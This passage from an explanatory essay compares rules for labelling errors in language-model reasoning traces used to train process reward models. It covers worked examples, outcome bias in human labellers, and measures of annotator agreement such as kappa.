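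The last of the five is about a class with 30 boys, three times as many girls, and a tenth as many nongendered children as boys. The trace begins with the claim that a tenth of the boys means "there is 1 boy for every 10 boys". The second line gives the number of boys as 3, and several more lines repeat variations on this. The trace then correctly adds 90 girls, 30 boys and 3 nongendered children to get 123. The annotator marked the first line, which is odd but not clearly false. The first clearly false statement is "3 boys" in the second line. The argument test could go either way, because the trace never shows where the 3 nongendered children come from, but most readers could supply 30/10 = 3.

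### Omissions

In OpenAI's example *x*² + *x* = 0, the solver answers *x* = −1 and leaves out *x* = 0. Dividing by *x* is acceptable because the solver first assumes that *x* is not 0. Without that assumption, the division would have been the first false claim.

The final step fails each of the three rules for a different reason. The answer is incomplete, the argument does not cover *x* = 0, and "*x* = −1" is false if it means there are no other solutions.

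The rules give different results for the version in which the solver has to prove that the solutions are integers and checks only −1. A labeller looking for false claims would pass the proof, unless they counted "we are done" as a false claim. The proof clearly fails only the argument test.

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a less serious omission. Its dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 traces in which Google's PaLM 2 attempts tasks such as sorting words or tracking shuffled objects. In one trace, the model has to put "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" in alphabetical order. By the second step it has "credulity" first and "hypochlorite" second, with the other two still to sort. The fourth step correctly puts "phone" before "ponderosa" but leaves "hypochlorite" out of the list. The fifth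 step gives all four words in the right order.

The dataset marks the fourth step as a mistake, presumably because its list is incomplete. But the three words are in the right order, the final answer is correct, and the second and fourth steps together establish the full order. The step would arguably pass under all three rules.

### Answers that are right by luck

Yeadon and colleagues found two traces that reached the right answer without a valid argument for it. In one, about a violin mute, the solver answered "down" because an amplitude decreases, although the question was about a frequency. The remark about the amplitude may be true, but the claim that the question asks about it is false. A labeller therefore has to check what a solver says about the problem as well as about physics.

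The other question comes from Kaluza-Klein theory, in which space has extra dimensions. A field can vibrate in an extra dimension in a series of patterns, each with a number called its eigenvalue. The task is to count the eigenvalues of a certain kind below 14. The solver argued that all of them except zero come in exactly equal pairs, then used a wrong frequency in its calculation. It counted zero and one pair, making three.

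The two eigenvalues in this supposed pair are about 11.79 and 11.85, so they are not equal. Both are below 14, so three is still the correct answer. If the question had asked about eigenvalues below 11.8, the correct count would have been two, but a solver that assumed equal pairs could only have answered one or three. The argument depends on the false claim about pairs, but the claim passes the answer test.

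The table gives the verdicts on all these traces.

| Trace | Original label | First false claim | Answer test | Argument test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies | Price line wrong | Calculator entry, if it counts as a claim | No error | No error |
| Boat | "0.2 litres for every 10 feet" wrong | Same line | No error | Same line, or the line with 1.6 |
| Bread crates | Line with the total of 55 wrong | Same line | No error if the labeller corrects both mistakes together | Same line |
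| Sea creatures | Blank line wrong | No error | No error | No error |
| Classroom | First line wrong | "3 boys" | No error | Depends on what the reader may supply |
| *x*² + *x* = 0 | Final step Bad | Final step, if it means "no other solutions" | Final step | Final step |
| Proof that the solutions are integers | Final step Bad | No error, unless "done" is a claim | No error | Final step |
| Word sorting | Fourth step wrong | No error | No error | No error |
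| Violin mute | Flawed | Mistaking what the question asks | No error | Same claim |
| Kaluza-Klein | Flawed | Equal pairs | No error | Same claim |

### Side remarks and unproved claims

Solvers often make claims that they never use. One of the physics questions asks for the amplitude of a wave after it has passed through a slab of material whose properties change over time. The solver wrongly said that the transmitted wave has a fixed wavelength, when its frequency is what stays fixed. The mistake affects the wave's phase but not its amplitude. A labeller who marks the first false claim must mark this statement as an error. The statement passes the answer test, and it passes the argument test once the labeller has checked that the derivation of the amplitude doesn't use it.

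*AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) turned this check into an explicit rule. The benchmark contains 3,872 traces in which models answer questions about audio recordings. A step counts as an error only if it contains an objectively incorrect claim and the solver either relies on that claim to derive the final answer or repeats it in the answer. The labeller marks a step "correct" if its false claim is an aside that the solver never uses.

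The rule is close to the argument test, but stricter when a solver supports its conclusion in two independent ways. If one of the two contains a false claim, the rule counts it as an error because the solver relied on it, even though the conclusion would stand without it. The rule probably doesn't match the ProcessBench convention, although the instructions say it does. Under the published ProcessBench guidelines, a wrong calculation is an error whether or not anything depends on it.

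To apply such a rule, a labeller has to know which steps depend on which. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a method in which a model lists the earlier steps that each step directly relies on, counting the question as step 0. The list should be short but include everything needed to verify the step fully. A claim that appears on no later step's list, and isn't part of the answer, is a side remark.

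A true but unproved claim passes both the first-false-claim rule and the answer test. If the solver skips a derivation and the next step is wrong, the labeller marks the next step as the error. If the conclusion depends on the unproved claim, a labeller applying the argument test has to decide whether a competent reader could prove it without doing the main work of the problem.

A true claim with a bad derivation is different from one with no derivation. A reader of the bread trace could add four numbers to confirm that Sam sold 65 crates. If the solver had stated that total without any working, most labellers would accept it. But the solver had just added the same numbers and got 55, so the written argument contradicts the claim.

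Guidelines also differ on what to do when the labeller can't decide. Zhao and colleagues told labellers to prefer "correct" if they were still unsure what they heard after replaying the audio. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, a study of how models handle altered versions of classic logic puzzles, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) told annotators to lean towards marking an error if the reasoning seemed questionable or poorly justified. An unproved claim could easily get opposite labels under these two instructions.

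### Abandoned attempts and repaired errors

Under Yeadon and colleagues' rule, a solver may apply conservation of energy correctly and then discard the approach. The labeller marks a step as an error if the solver applies conservation of energy incorrectly or makes an algebra mistake that leads it to reject an approach.

Under the argument test, mistakes in an abandoned attempt usually don't matter, because the final argument doesn't use that attempt. The exception is an argument by elimination. If a solver chooses option C because it has ruled out A, B and D, a mistake in ruling out B is a mistake in the argument for C. The labeller should check whether the solver merely moved on from the failed attempt or drew a conclusion from its failure.

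*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a stricter rule. It prompts a model to label a step incorrect if the solver later had to correct a flaw in it, even when the final answer is right. These flaws include a "misleading direction" that the step caused, so a reasonable attempt that led nowhere could count as incorrect, whereas OpenAI's labellers could have given it the highest mark.

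Before treating an error as repaired, the labeller has to check that the solver did repair it. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) counts a repair as successful only if the earlier result was wrong and the solver made a genuine attempt to check it, found the mistake and replaced the result with a correct one, without introducing a new error. A check that confirms the earlier result never counts as a successful repair.

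A trace in *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) contains both a failed check and a successful one. The problem gives the distances and times of five runners and asks who had the second-highest average speed. In step 5, the solver calculates Briana's speed as 4/2.5 = 0.625, when it should be 1.6. Step 6 uses this figure to put Carla second, and step 7 repeats the ranking. Step 8 rechecks the numbers but inverts Briana's division, as 2.5/4 = 0.625, and finds no error. Step 9 identifies the mistake, changes the speed to 1.6 and puts Briana second. Steps 10 and 11 confirm this correct answer.

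Step 5 contains the first false claim. It passes the argument test, because steps 9 and 10 still establish the answer if a labeller crosses out 0.625 and the rankings based on it. The result of the answer test again depends on which version is used. The finished trace has the right answer, but the solver had to undo step 5 to reach it, so step 5 is a major mistake under the definition that Uesato and colleagues used.

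In a similar case from the physics traces, a solver stated that a matrix had rank 1, then several steps later calculated that its rank was a larger number, *d*. The wrong rank plays no part in the final derivation, but Yeadon and colleagues still marked the original statement.

### Steps that depend on an earlier error

Steps 6 and 7 of the running trace show why steps after an error are hard to label. If Briana's speed were 0.625, Carla would be second, so the reasoning is valid even though the conclusion is false.

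The simplest policy is to stop labelling at the first error. Tyen and colleagues had their annotators skip the remaining steps, so nobody had to judge a step that followed correctly from an earlier mistake. Lightman and colleagues also chose to stop there, and noted that further labels would have given process supervision an even greater information advantage over outcome supervision.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* gives a more theoretical reason. Once a trace contains an error, the correctness of any single later step is "ill-defined". The paper therefore labels each opening portion of a trace, from the question up to a given step, by whether it contains an error anywhere. If one portion contains an error, every longer portion of that trace does too.

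Stopping at the first error discards everything after it. In the word-sorting trace, the label doesn't show that the solver put the missing word back in the next step. Uesato and colleagues labelled all later steps "incorrect", which is accurate as a description of the trace so far. As a judgement of individual steps, the label would be misleading, because in the running trace it would apply to the step that finds the mistake and to the right answer.

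Zhao and colleagues instead label every step, and mark a later step incorrect if it uses an earlier false claim as a premise. In one of their examples, a recording has three speakers but the solver lists only two. In the next step, the solver states that there are two distinct speakers, and in the last, it concludes that the answer is two. All three steps get negative scores, −0.8 for the original mistake and −0.7 for each of the others.

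A step that restates the current position without strengthening a false conclusion is supposed to count as correct. But the middle step in this example does little more than restate the count, so labellers may find it hard to decide whether it counts as correct. An inherited error also takes the same type as the original, so the labels don't show whether a step introduced a mistake or inherited one. The benchmark's 9,693 incorrect steps include both.

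The rule is also ambiguous about errors that the solver later repairs. It counts a false claim only if the solver relies on it in "the chain that derives the final answer". In the running trace, steps 6 and 7 rely on the wrong speed, but the final answer comes from steps 9 and 10. Step 5 is therefore not an error if "the chain" is read narrowly, but steps 5 to 8 are all errors if it includes abandoned lines of reasoning.

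Other researchers record inherited and new mistakes separately. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) uses the term "accumulation error" for a step that is valid in isolation but rests on a false premise, and "native error" for a mistake in the step itself. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis tasks, adds a counterfactual check. It counts a failure as inherited only if the current task used the faulty earlier result, contains no obvious new error, and would probably have succeeded if that result had been correct. This check essentially applies the answer test to one part of the work.

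Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had annotators split each step into a premise and a conclusion and judge both. The main categories are:

| Premise | Conclusion | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct and validly derived | Logically sound step |
| Correct | Incorrect | Deductive failure |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | Compounded failure |
| Incorrect | Correct by coincidence | Fortuitous correctness |

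A fifth category covers sentences that only restate something. Annotators also recorded where a false premise came from, and labelled it a "cascading error" if it came from an earlier conclusion. The line in the bread trace that gives a shortfall of 55 would be fortuitously correct if its premise were that 120 − 55 gives the number of crates sold.

This scheme keeps the most information about each step, but it doesn't record which earlier step supplied the false premise or whether the solver later corrected the error. Anyone training a PRM also has to reduce the categories to a single label, and so decide whether valid reasoning from a false premise counts as correct.

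It is also easy to confuse a true conclusion with a valid one. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues automated the scheme, they prompted a model to assume the premise was true and judge whether the conclusion followed. Taken literally, this instruction makes the conclusion of step 6 in the running trace "right", because Carla would be second if Briana's speed were 0.625. The step would then count as fortuitously correct, because its premise is wrong and its conclusion is "right", even though the conclusion is actually false.

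Yang and colleagues use two rules to label steps after the first error. Under "error propagation", a step that builds on a mistake without correcting it is incorrect. Under "error cessation", a step that corrects the mistake, or starts a new approach without errors, is correct. In the running trace, steps 5 to 8 get 0 and steps 9 to 11 get 1.

These labels show the repair but do not distinguish inherited mistakes from new ones, because steps 6, 7 and 8 all score 0. The written explanations show that steps 6 and 7 are wrong because they use the result of step 5, while step 8 is wrong because the solver reversed the division. The next table applies the different policies to the same trace.

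| Policy | Step 5: wrong speed | Steps 6–7: ranking based on it | Step 8: failed check | Steps 9–11: repair and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyen and colleagues | Incorrect | No label | No label | No label |
| Uesato and colleagues | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Zhao and colleagues, broad reading | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct |
| Zhao and colleagues, narrow reading | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
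| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | New error | Inherited error | New error | Sound |
| Yang and colleagues | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct |

### Whether labels after the first error help

Yang and colleagues first tested three existing PRMs on solutions with right answers. The PRMs accepted 98%, 93% and 79% of the solutions without errors. For solutions with errors that the solver later corrected, the rates fell to 88%, 59% and 27%. The researchers treated the drop as a weakness, which is fair under the argument test if the corrections were complete. Under the first-false-claim rule, these rejections were correct, and the PRMs should have rejected more of the solutions with corrected errors.

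They then trained PRMs with and without the labels after the first error, and used each to pick one of 64 solutions per problem. The PRM trained with the extra labels picked a correct answer for 79.2% of 500 problems from the MATH dataset, compared with 78.0% for the one trained without them. On the 2024 AIME, a harder competition with 30 problems, the figures were 23.3% and 20.0%, a difference of one problem.

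Part of the benefit may come from having more labels. When the researchers gave the first-error PRM enough additional solutions to have as many labels as the other PRM, both scored 79.2% on MATH. On AIME, the first-error PRM scored 16.7%, two problems fewer than the other. Labelling the later steps therefore makes better use of each solution, but there is little evidence that it teaches a PRM anything that extra solutions could not.

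The way a system scores whole traces matters too. If it multiplies the step scores, the running trace will score close to 0 because of steps 5 to 8, however good the repair. Yang and colleagues used the score of the last step instead, which allows a trace to recover. But under their instructions, the last step is labelled 1 if its answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. The final line of the boat trace would apparently get 1, although the working above it gives 1.6. The score used to choose between traces is therefore trained on labels that depend on the final answer, not the working.

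## Choosing what labellers see and which solutions they label

Yang and colleagues' rule for labelling the last step refers to the reference answer. Even when a rule doesn't mention the answer, labellers who know it may be more forgiving of a doubtful step that led to it. Researchers who choose traces by their final answers also decide which kinds of mistake labellers see.

### What labellers see

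Uesato and colleagues showed annotators the dataset's full solution next to the model's trace. A written solution makes checking quicker, but it also gives annotators one method to compare the trace with. That may be why some of the annotators' corrections followed the dataset's solution too closely.

Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions from the PRM800K labellers to avoid biasing them towards one path. They gave labellers the final answer because it can help them "resolve their own misunderstandings". For example, a labeller who has misread the question might be about to mark a sound step wrong, but reread the question after noticing that the solution reached the right answer.

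This arrangement protects a solver who uses an unusual method. However, a labeller who knows only the final answer can still excuse a bad step because the solution reached that answer. PRM800K's labellers did have to check that the last step gave the correct answer, but a program was already grading final answers and could have done most of that checking.

ProcessBench provides a better argument for showing labellers the whole solution. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, who had to find errors but not solve the problems. The annotators still hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a competition problem, which affected the speed and quality of their work. Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions and answers, but still told them to check every step of the trace. They made this change in response to feedback and didn't test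 it in an experiment, so it doesn't show how much the labels improved or whether annotators became more lenient.

Researchers who use models as labellers usually supply the answer too. Zeng and colleagues tell the model in their prompt that it may use the answer when classifying steps. Yang and colleagues gave the answer to their main labeller, OpenAI's o1, and then had people check its labels. The checkers saw the reference answer and o1's explanation of each label, and they accepted the label if both it and the explanation seemed reasonable. By this measure o1 was accurate 96.3% of the time. But the checkers reviewed o1's labels instead of producing their own, and if the answer had swayed o1, it could easily have swayed them as well.

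Zhao and colleagues gave annotators the correct answer but tried to limit how they used it. They told their model annotators not to "retro-justify from the ground truth", and required each label to follow from the audio, the question and the step alone. They told human annotators not to infer unsupported evidence from the final answer. For instance, an annotator who can't hear a dog on the recording shouldn't decide that there is one because the correct answer mentions a dog. These instructions are sensible, but a finished label doesn't show whether the annotator followed them.

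### How researchers choose the traces

OpenAI collected PRM800K in two phases. In the first, which produced about 5% of the labels, labellers rated several possible next steps, and the solution continued from one they had approved. If every option was bad, they could write a step themselves. Most of the finished solutions (85.1%) reached the correct answer, but none included a step that a labeller had rejected. This phase could therefore supply very few flawed solutions with correct answers.

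In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance. Lightman and colleagues ranked them with their best PRM so far and sent labellers the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, which they called "convincing wrong-answer solutions". They did this in ten rounds and retrained the PRM between rounds. If a PRM gives a high score to a solution with a wrong answer, it has almost certainly accepted at least one bad step, so labels for that solution are likely to be useful for training. Labels for obviously bad solutions are less informative.

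Lightman and colleagues tested this method in a simulation where a large PRM replaced human labellers. They used it to choose 80% of the traces and filled the rest with the most convincing remaining traces, whether or not their answers were right. This was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing traces at random. As in their main test, though, they scored the resulting reward models only by how often the models picked right answers.

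Only 13.2% of the solutions in the second phase reached the correct answer. The researchers had added some of these by hand, and others were included because the grading program had mistakenly marked their answers wrong.

Uesato and colleagues selected problems rather than individual traces. For their training data, they chose problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and had people annotate three traces for each. They wanted to focus a limited budget on difficult problems, and noted that three traces per problem would still include some right answers.

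### Looking for the start of a known failure

A labeller who sees the correct answer alongside a wrong-answer trace knows before reading the first step that something has gone wrong. In one PRM800K record, the task is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The correct answer is 40,000, but the solver answered 320,000. The first two steps only describe the plan. In the third, the solver writes that 200,000 = 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is false because 2⁵ × 10⁴ is 320,000. The labeller marked this step wrong.

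Knowing the answer did no harm here, because the third step is false whatever the final answer is, and a labeller who knows there is a mistake is less likely to skim past it. But the labeller only had to find where the failure began, not decide whether the mistake was serious enough to count.

The two questions can have different answers when a trace contains more than one mistake. In Yeadon and colleagues' example, step 2 gives the wrong height and step 7 contains a separate mistake. A labeller looking for the cause of the wrong answer may well choose step 7, and first-error labelling would then count the false statement in step 2 as correct. The labeller would in effect be applying the answer test, even if the written rule says to mark the first false claim.

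When a flawed trace reaches the right answer, the labeller has no sign that there is a mistake to find. A labeller who finds one must still decide whether it matters, and the answer test and the argument test often give different results. Labellers who work mainly on wrong answers rarely face this decision, so they get little practice at it and researchers get little evidence of how they make it.

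Uesato and colleagues required candidate annotators to label at least three of four traces correctly. They used only traces where three of the researchers had agreed on the first major mistake, so the screening tested whether candidates could find a clear mistake, not what they would do with a debatable one.

The debatable cases came up later, when Uesato and colleagues measured how often each model reasoned badly. They used only traces with right answers, and annotators agreed much less often than they had on the training data. These annotators could also see the dataset's solution. If that made them lenient, the true rates of flawed reasoning are higher than the reported ones. Leniency is less likely to explain the gap between models trained on final answers and models trained by imitation, because every trace in both groups had the right answer.

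### Balanced selection and its limits

ProcessBench contains 1,700 traces with right answers and 1,700 with wrong answers. The annotators found an error in 521 of the right-answer traces, so the benchmark tests the labelling rule on far more of the difficult cases. But these cases are unevenly spread. Suppose a judge ignores the reasoning and reports an error whenever the final answer is wrong. The table shows how often this judge would agree with the annotators about whether a trace contains an error.

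| Source of the problems | Right-answer traces | Right-answer traces with an error | Agreement of a judge who looks only at the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 98.3% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 90.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 83.9% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 74.1% |

This judge would disagree with one who reads the reasoning on only seven of the 400 GSM8K traces. It would do worse if it also had to locate the errors, but asking only whether a trace is sound tests little beyond the final answer on these easier problems.

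The judge is right about every wrong-answer trace partly because Zheng and colleagues discarded any that the annotators found no errors in. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of scientific and logical reasoning, applies the same filter. In ProcessBench, the filter removed fewer than 1% of traces, mostly for Olympiad-level problems. This barely changes the totals, but it removes the traces where a sound argument conflicts with the reference answer, such as the metal-fatigue solution that used a different standard number of load cycles. Such traces can also show that a reference answer is wrong. Annotators might have identified more of them without seeing the reference answers, since few people will call a solution faultless when they can see that its answer doesn't match.

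*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) describes the opposite kind of selection, starting with fairly easy questions about images that several models reliably answer correctly. A model then inserts one mistake into a sound response but leaves the correct final answer unchanged. The judge under test has to prefer the original, and it can't tell the two versions apart by checking their final answers.

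Some of the inserted mistakes are deliberately minor, such as a miscopied symbol or mixed-up units. The jellyfish equation, 15/(1/15) = 90, would probably belong in this group. The benchmark ranks the clean version higher even when the mistake is this small, which is easier to defend than calling the whole flawed response incorrect. Inserting mistakes guarantees a supply of flawed traces that reach the right answer, but these mistakes may be easier to spot than the ones models make naturally.

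The next table compares what labellers saw and which traces they worked on in the main datasets.

| Dataset | Labellers | What they saw besides the problem and trace | Choice of traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, training | People | Reference solution | Problems where the most common answer was wrong |
| Uesato and colleagues, evaluation | People | Reference solution | Right answers only |
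| Lightman and colleagues, second phase | People | Final answer | Mostly convincing wrong answers |
| Zheng and colleagues | People | Reference solution and answer | Equal numbers of right and wrong answers |
| Zeng and colleagues | A model | Final answer | All traces of acceptable length with a readable answer |
| Zhao and colleagues | Models, with human review | Final answer | Traces from six models, 46.6% with right answers |

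### Experiments on outcome bias

Psychologists have studied a similar problem, called outcome bias, in how people judge others' decisions. It is the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out, even when the rater knows everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies of it with undergraduates.

In the first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the man had died.

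Every student rated both versions of each case, spaced well apart. Across the seven pairs, they rated the successful version 0.70 points higher on average. They rated it higher in 44.3% of comparisons, lower in 9.3%, and the same in the rest. Many said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, so the experiment may have understated the bias.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people recruited online. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, and each participant saw only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier rating. The effect, measured as Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages in standard deviations), was between 0.77 and 1.10, depending on whether the patient or the physician had made the decision. The original experiment gave 0.21 to 0.53, but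 the figures aren't strictly comparable because the original compared ratings by the same people and the replication compared different groups.

Participants also said whether outcomes should count when judging a decision. Among those who said they shouldn't, the effect was still 0.64, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.21 to 1.08. This is a reason to doubt that telling labellers to ignore the answer will be enough. However, the participants weren't told to ignore the outcome before giving their ratings, and they had to confirm whether the operation had succeeded, which may have drawn their attention to the outcome. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this study as the only recorded replication of the 1988 paper.

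Outcome bias is related to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. Baron and Hershey thought the two could combine, since a bad outcome that seems likely in hindsight makes the decision look worse. In *Looking back on the London Olympics*, Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch instead reported that outcome and hindsight have independent effects on how people evaluate decisions. If they are right, a labeller could remember correctly how uncertain a solver's choice had been and still mark it down because it failed.

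### How far the experiments apply to step labels

The students knew the odds of the operation, so its result gave them no further evidence about whether the decision had been sensible. In mathematics, though, a wrong final answer shows that there is an error in the reasoning, the reading of the question or the reference answer. A right answer is weaker evidence, but it makes sound reasoning more likely. Baron and Hershey accepted that outcomes can be useful evidence when the judge lacks other information, and a labeller who can't follow a step is in that position.

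Going by the ProcessBench counts, a right answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning on harder problems. A labeller who assumed that every right answer came from sound reasoning would seldom be wrong about grade-school problems, but would be wrong about half the time on the hardest ones. A right answer also doesn't show whether any particular step is correct.

Judging a model's choice of method is the closest parallel to the medical cases. OpenAI's labellers had to decide whether a smart person might reasonably have tried an approach, and Nath and colleagues asked annotators whether a search was a reasonable action. The model chooses an approach or a search without knowing whether it will work, and a labeller who knows that it failed may judge the choice too harshly.

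A calculation leaves less room for bias because the labeller can check it. Knowing the answer could still affect whether the labeller does so, and whether a mistake seems important enough to mark.

Uesato and colleagues, Lightman and colleagues, and Zheng and colleagues did not report a controlled comparison between step labels from people who saw the answer and labels for the same traces from people who didn't. Zeng and colleagues removed the answer from a model's prompt, but they also removed the label definitions. The medical experiments make outcome bias in step labels plausible, but they can't show how large it is.

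### Whether to show the answer

The case for showing labellers the answer is strongest on hard problems, where a labeller without it may have to nearly solve the problem before judging a step. This takes time and leads to wrong labels, which harm a PRM as much as wrong labels caused by bias.

But if labellers let the reference answer decide doubtful cases, the labels add less to what a program can already find by comparing final answers. The PRM also won't have the reference answer when it scores new traces. If the same slip is labelled "correct" in a trace with a right answer and "incorrect" in one with a wrong answer, the PRM has to estimate whether the final answer is right in order to predict the label, which is what an ORM is for. Labellers who trust a wrong reference answer will also mislabel steps.

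Hiding the answer should do little harm on grade-school problems, because most labellers can work it out themselves. Labellers need the most help on Olympiad problems, but solutions that reach the right answer through flawed steps are also most common there, so any bias from seeing the answer could affect more labels.

The simplest safeguard is to hide the answer completely and let a program check the last step. Labellers can still use a calculator or look up a theorem, and they can mark a step "unsure" if they can't judge it. On hard problems, this may leave many steps without a usable label.

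Researchers could also reveal the answer after the labeller has recorded a first judgement, and keep both labels if the labeller revises it. The answer can then clear up a misunderstanding, and researchers can see how often labels change after it is revealed. People may stick to their first judgement, as many of Baron and Hershey's students did, which would preserve mistaken labels as well as sound ones. Researchers could therefore accept any change that the labeller justifies from the problem or the trace, such as by pointing to a condition they had overlooked, but not a change justified only by the answer being right. Some labels would change after a second look even without the answer, so a comparison group should get the second look alone.

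Researchers could also randomly choose which labellers see the answer, as Aiyer and colleagues did with the outcome of the operation. If labellers who see the answer mark fewer errors in the same traces with correct answers, the difference estimates the effect of seeing it. This is the clearest test, but it needs at least two labels for every trace. It also can't show which labels the answer changed, because two people often disagree anyway.

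Using several labellers doesn't solve the problem if they all see the answer. Zheng and colleagues kept a trace only if three experts agreed on its label, and Zhao and colleagues brought in a third person when two reviewers disagreed. These procedures catch individual mistakes, but they miss a slip that every labeller excuses because the answer is right.

For a large dataset, the best default seems to be showing labellers the answer after they have made a first judgement. They still get most of the answer's help, and comparing their judgements before and after shows most of its influence. Researchers could then measure that influence properly on a small random sample, using one group of labellers who see the answer and another who don't.

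Hiding the answer works less well if labellers can guess whether it is right. In the second phase of PRM800K, almost seven in eight solutions had wrong answers, so an experienced labeller could reasonably have expected an error in any new trace. To avoid this, researchers would have to mix in many more right-answer traces and choose them with some care, because the share containing errors varies widely between problem sets. At the rates found in ProcessBench, about 35 of 1,000 right-answer traces for GSM8K problems would contain an error, compared with about 520 of 1,000 for Omni-MATH.

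## Measuring whether labellers agree

Two people can follow the same rule and still label the same trace differently. To find out how often this happens, researchers have two or more people label some of the traces independently and then compare the labels. They often publish a single agreement figure, but agreement can be very different for traces with right answers than for traces with wrong ones.

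### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two labellers give the same label. It can be high by chance when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two labellers judge the same 100 traces and each call ten flawed. If they picked their ten at random, they would on average both flag one trace and both pass 81, so they would agree on 82.

Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds this level. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label, then

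kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 if the labellers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. If the two labellers in the example agreed on 90 traces, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction but starts from disagreement. It is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It handles more than two labellers and missing labels, which is useful when different people label different traces. An alpha of 0.46, for example, means labellers disagreed 54% as often as they would have by chance.

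### Agreement on right-answer traces

For their training data, Uesato and colleagues compared which step each annotator marked as the first major mistake. Two annotators agreed 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. For their evaluation, which used only traces with right answers, they compared whether each annotator judged the whole trace sound. Agreement was 87%, but kappa was only 0.34.

The chance agreement in the evaluation follows from rearranging the formula:

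*p*ₑ = (*p*ₒ − kappa) / (1 − kappa) = (0.87 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.80.

Annotators assigning the same mix of labels at random would have agreed on about 80% of the traces. The real annotators agreed on only seven percentage points more. For the training data, chance agreement was about 6%, although rounding in the published figures means it could be anywhere from 0 to 12%. Chance agreement was low there because the annotators had to pick the same step, and a typical trace had about six.

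The chance agreement of 0.80 also gives a rough estimate of how often annotators flagged right-answer traces as flawed. If each annotator flags a share *q* of the traces, chance agreement is *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which equals 0.80 when *q* is about 0.11. For raw agreement to be 87%, both annotators must have flagged the same 4.6% or so of the traces. So when one annotator called a trace flawed, the other agreed only about 41% of the time, compared with about 93% when one called a trace sound.

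The kappa of 0.34 may be low partly because few traces were flawed, since kappa tends to be low when one label is rare. But the 41% figure is low even without a correction for chance. The evaluation was trying to count flawed traces, so the annotators' agreement about the sound ones is little reassurance.

Uesato and colleagues attributed the difference to the fact that a trace with a wrong final answer often contains a fairly clear-cut mistake, whereas it can be harder to say whether a step is incorrect when the final answer is right. The traces they printed support this. For example, annotators would probably struggle to agree reliably on whether a calculator entry of 0.1000000000000002 is an error when it changes nothing.

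But the training figure is biased upwards. Before calculating it, the researchers removed every annotator who had agreed with others less than 75% of the time on problems that two people had labelled. These were four of the 21 annotators, and they had produced 21% of the labels. The researchers then measured agreement on the same problems they had used to choose whom to remove. They acknowledged the bias but expected it to be small because most annotators agreed with the others either very often or rarely.

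This filter may have affected the raw figures more than is apparent. If four annotators supplied about a fifth of the labels, well over a third of the original pairs probably included at least one of them. If those pairs agreed, say, 60% of the time, agreement across all pairs would have been about 80%, lower than in the evaluation. But kappa would still have been close to 0.8, so the filter is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.915 and 0.34.

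### Which traces both annotators flagged

For each model, Uesato and colleagues also reported the share of right-answer traces that both annotators marked as flawed and the share that at least one marked as flawed. The difference between the two is the share on which the annotators disagreed. The table gives estimates of kappa for four of the ten models, calculated from these shares by assuming that both annotators flagged traces equally often.

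| Model | Flagged by both | Flagged by at least one | Raw agreement | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on final answers | 7.9% | 31.7% | 76.2% | 0.25 |
| Trained by imitation | 4.8% | 18.0% | 86.8% | 0.35 |
| Trained by imitation, PRM chooses the trace | 0.5% | 6.5% | 94.0% | 0.11 |
| Trained by imitation, then against an ORM, which also chooses the trace | 0.0% | 6.8% | 93.2% | −0.04 |

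For the model trained on final answers, both annotators flagged only a quarter of the traces that at least one of them flagged. For the model in the last row, they never flagged the same trace, so kappa cannot be above zero, no matter how many of the flags came from each annotator. Raw agreement for that model is still 93%.

The last row is the model that wrote the jellyfish solution. Its published rate of flawed reasoning, 3.4%, is the lowest in the study, and the researchers present it in their abstract as an improvement on an earlier best of 14.0%. The figure is the midpoint between 0.0% and 6.8%. The published numbers could mean that every flag was a false alarm, or that each annotator caught real mistakes that the other missed or excused. They can't support a ranking of the best models, whose rates run from 3.4% to 3.8%, and the researchers warned that these rates contain significant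 noise.

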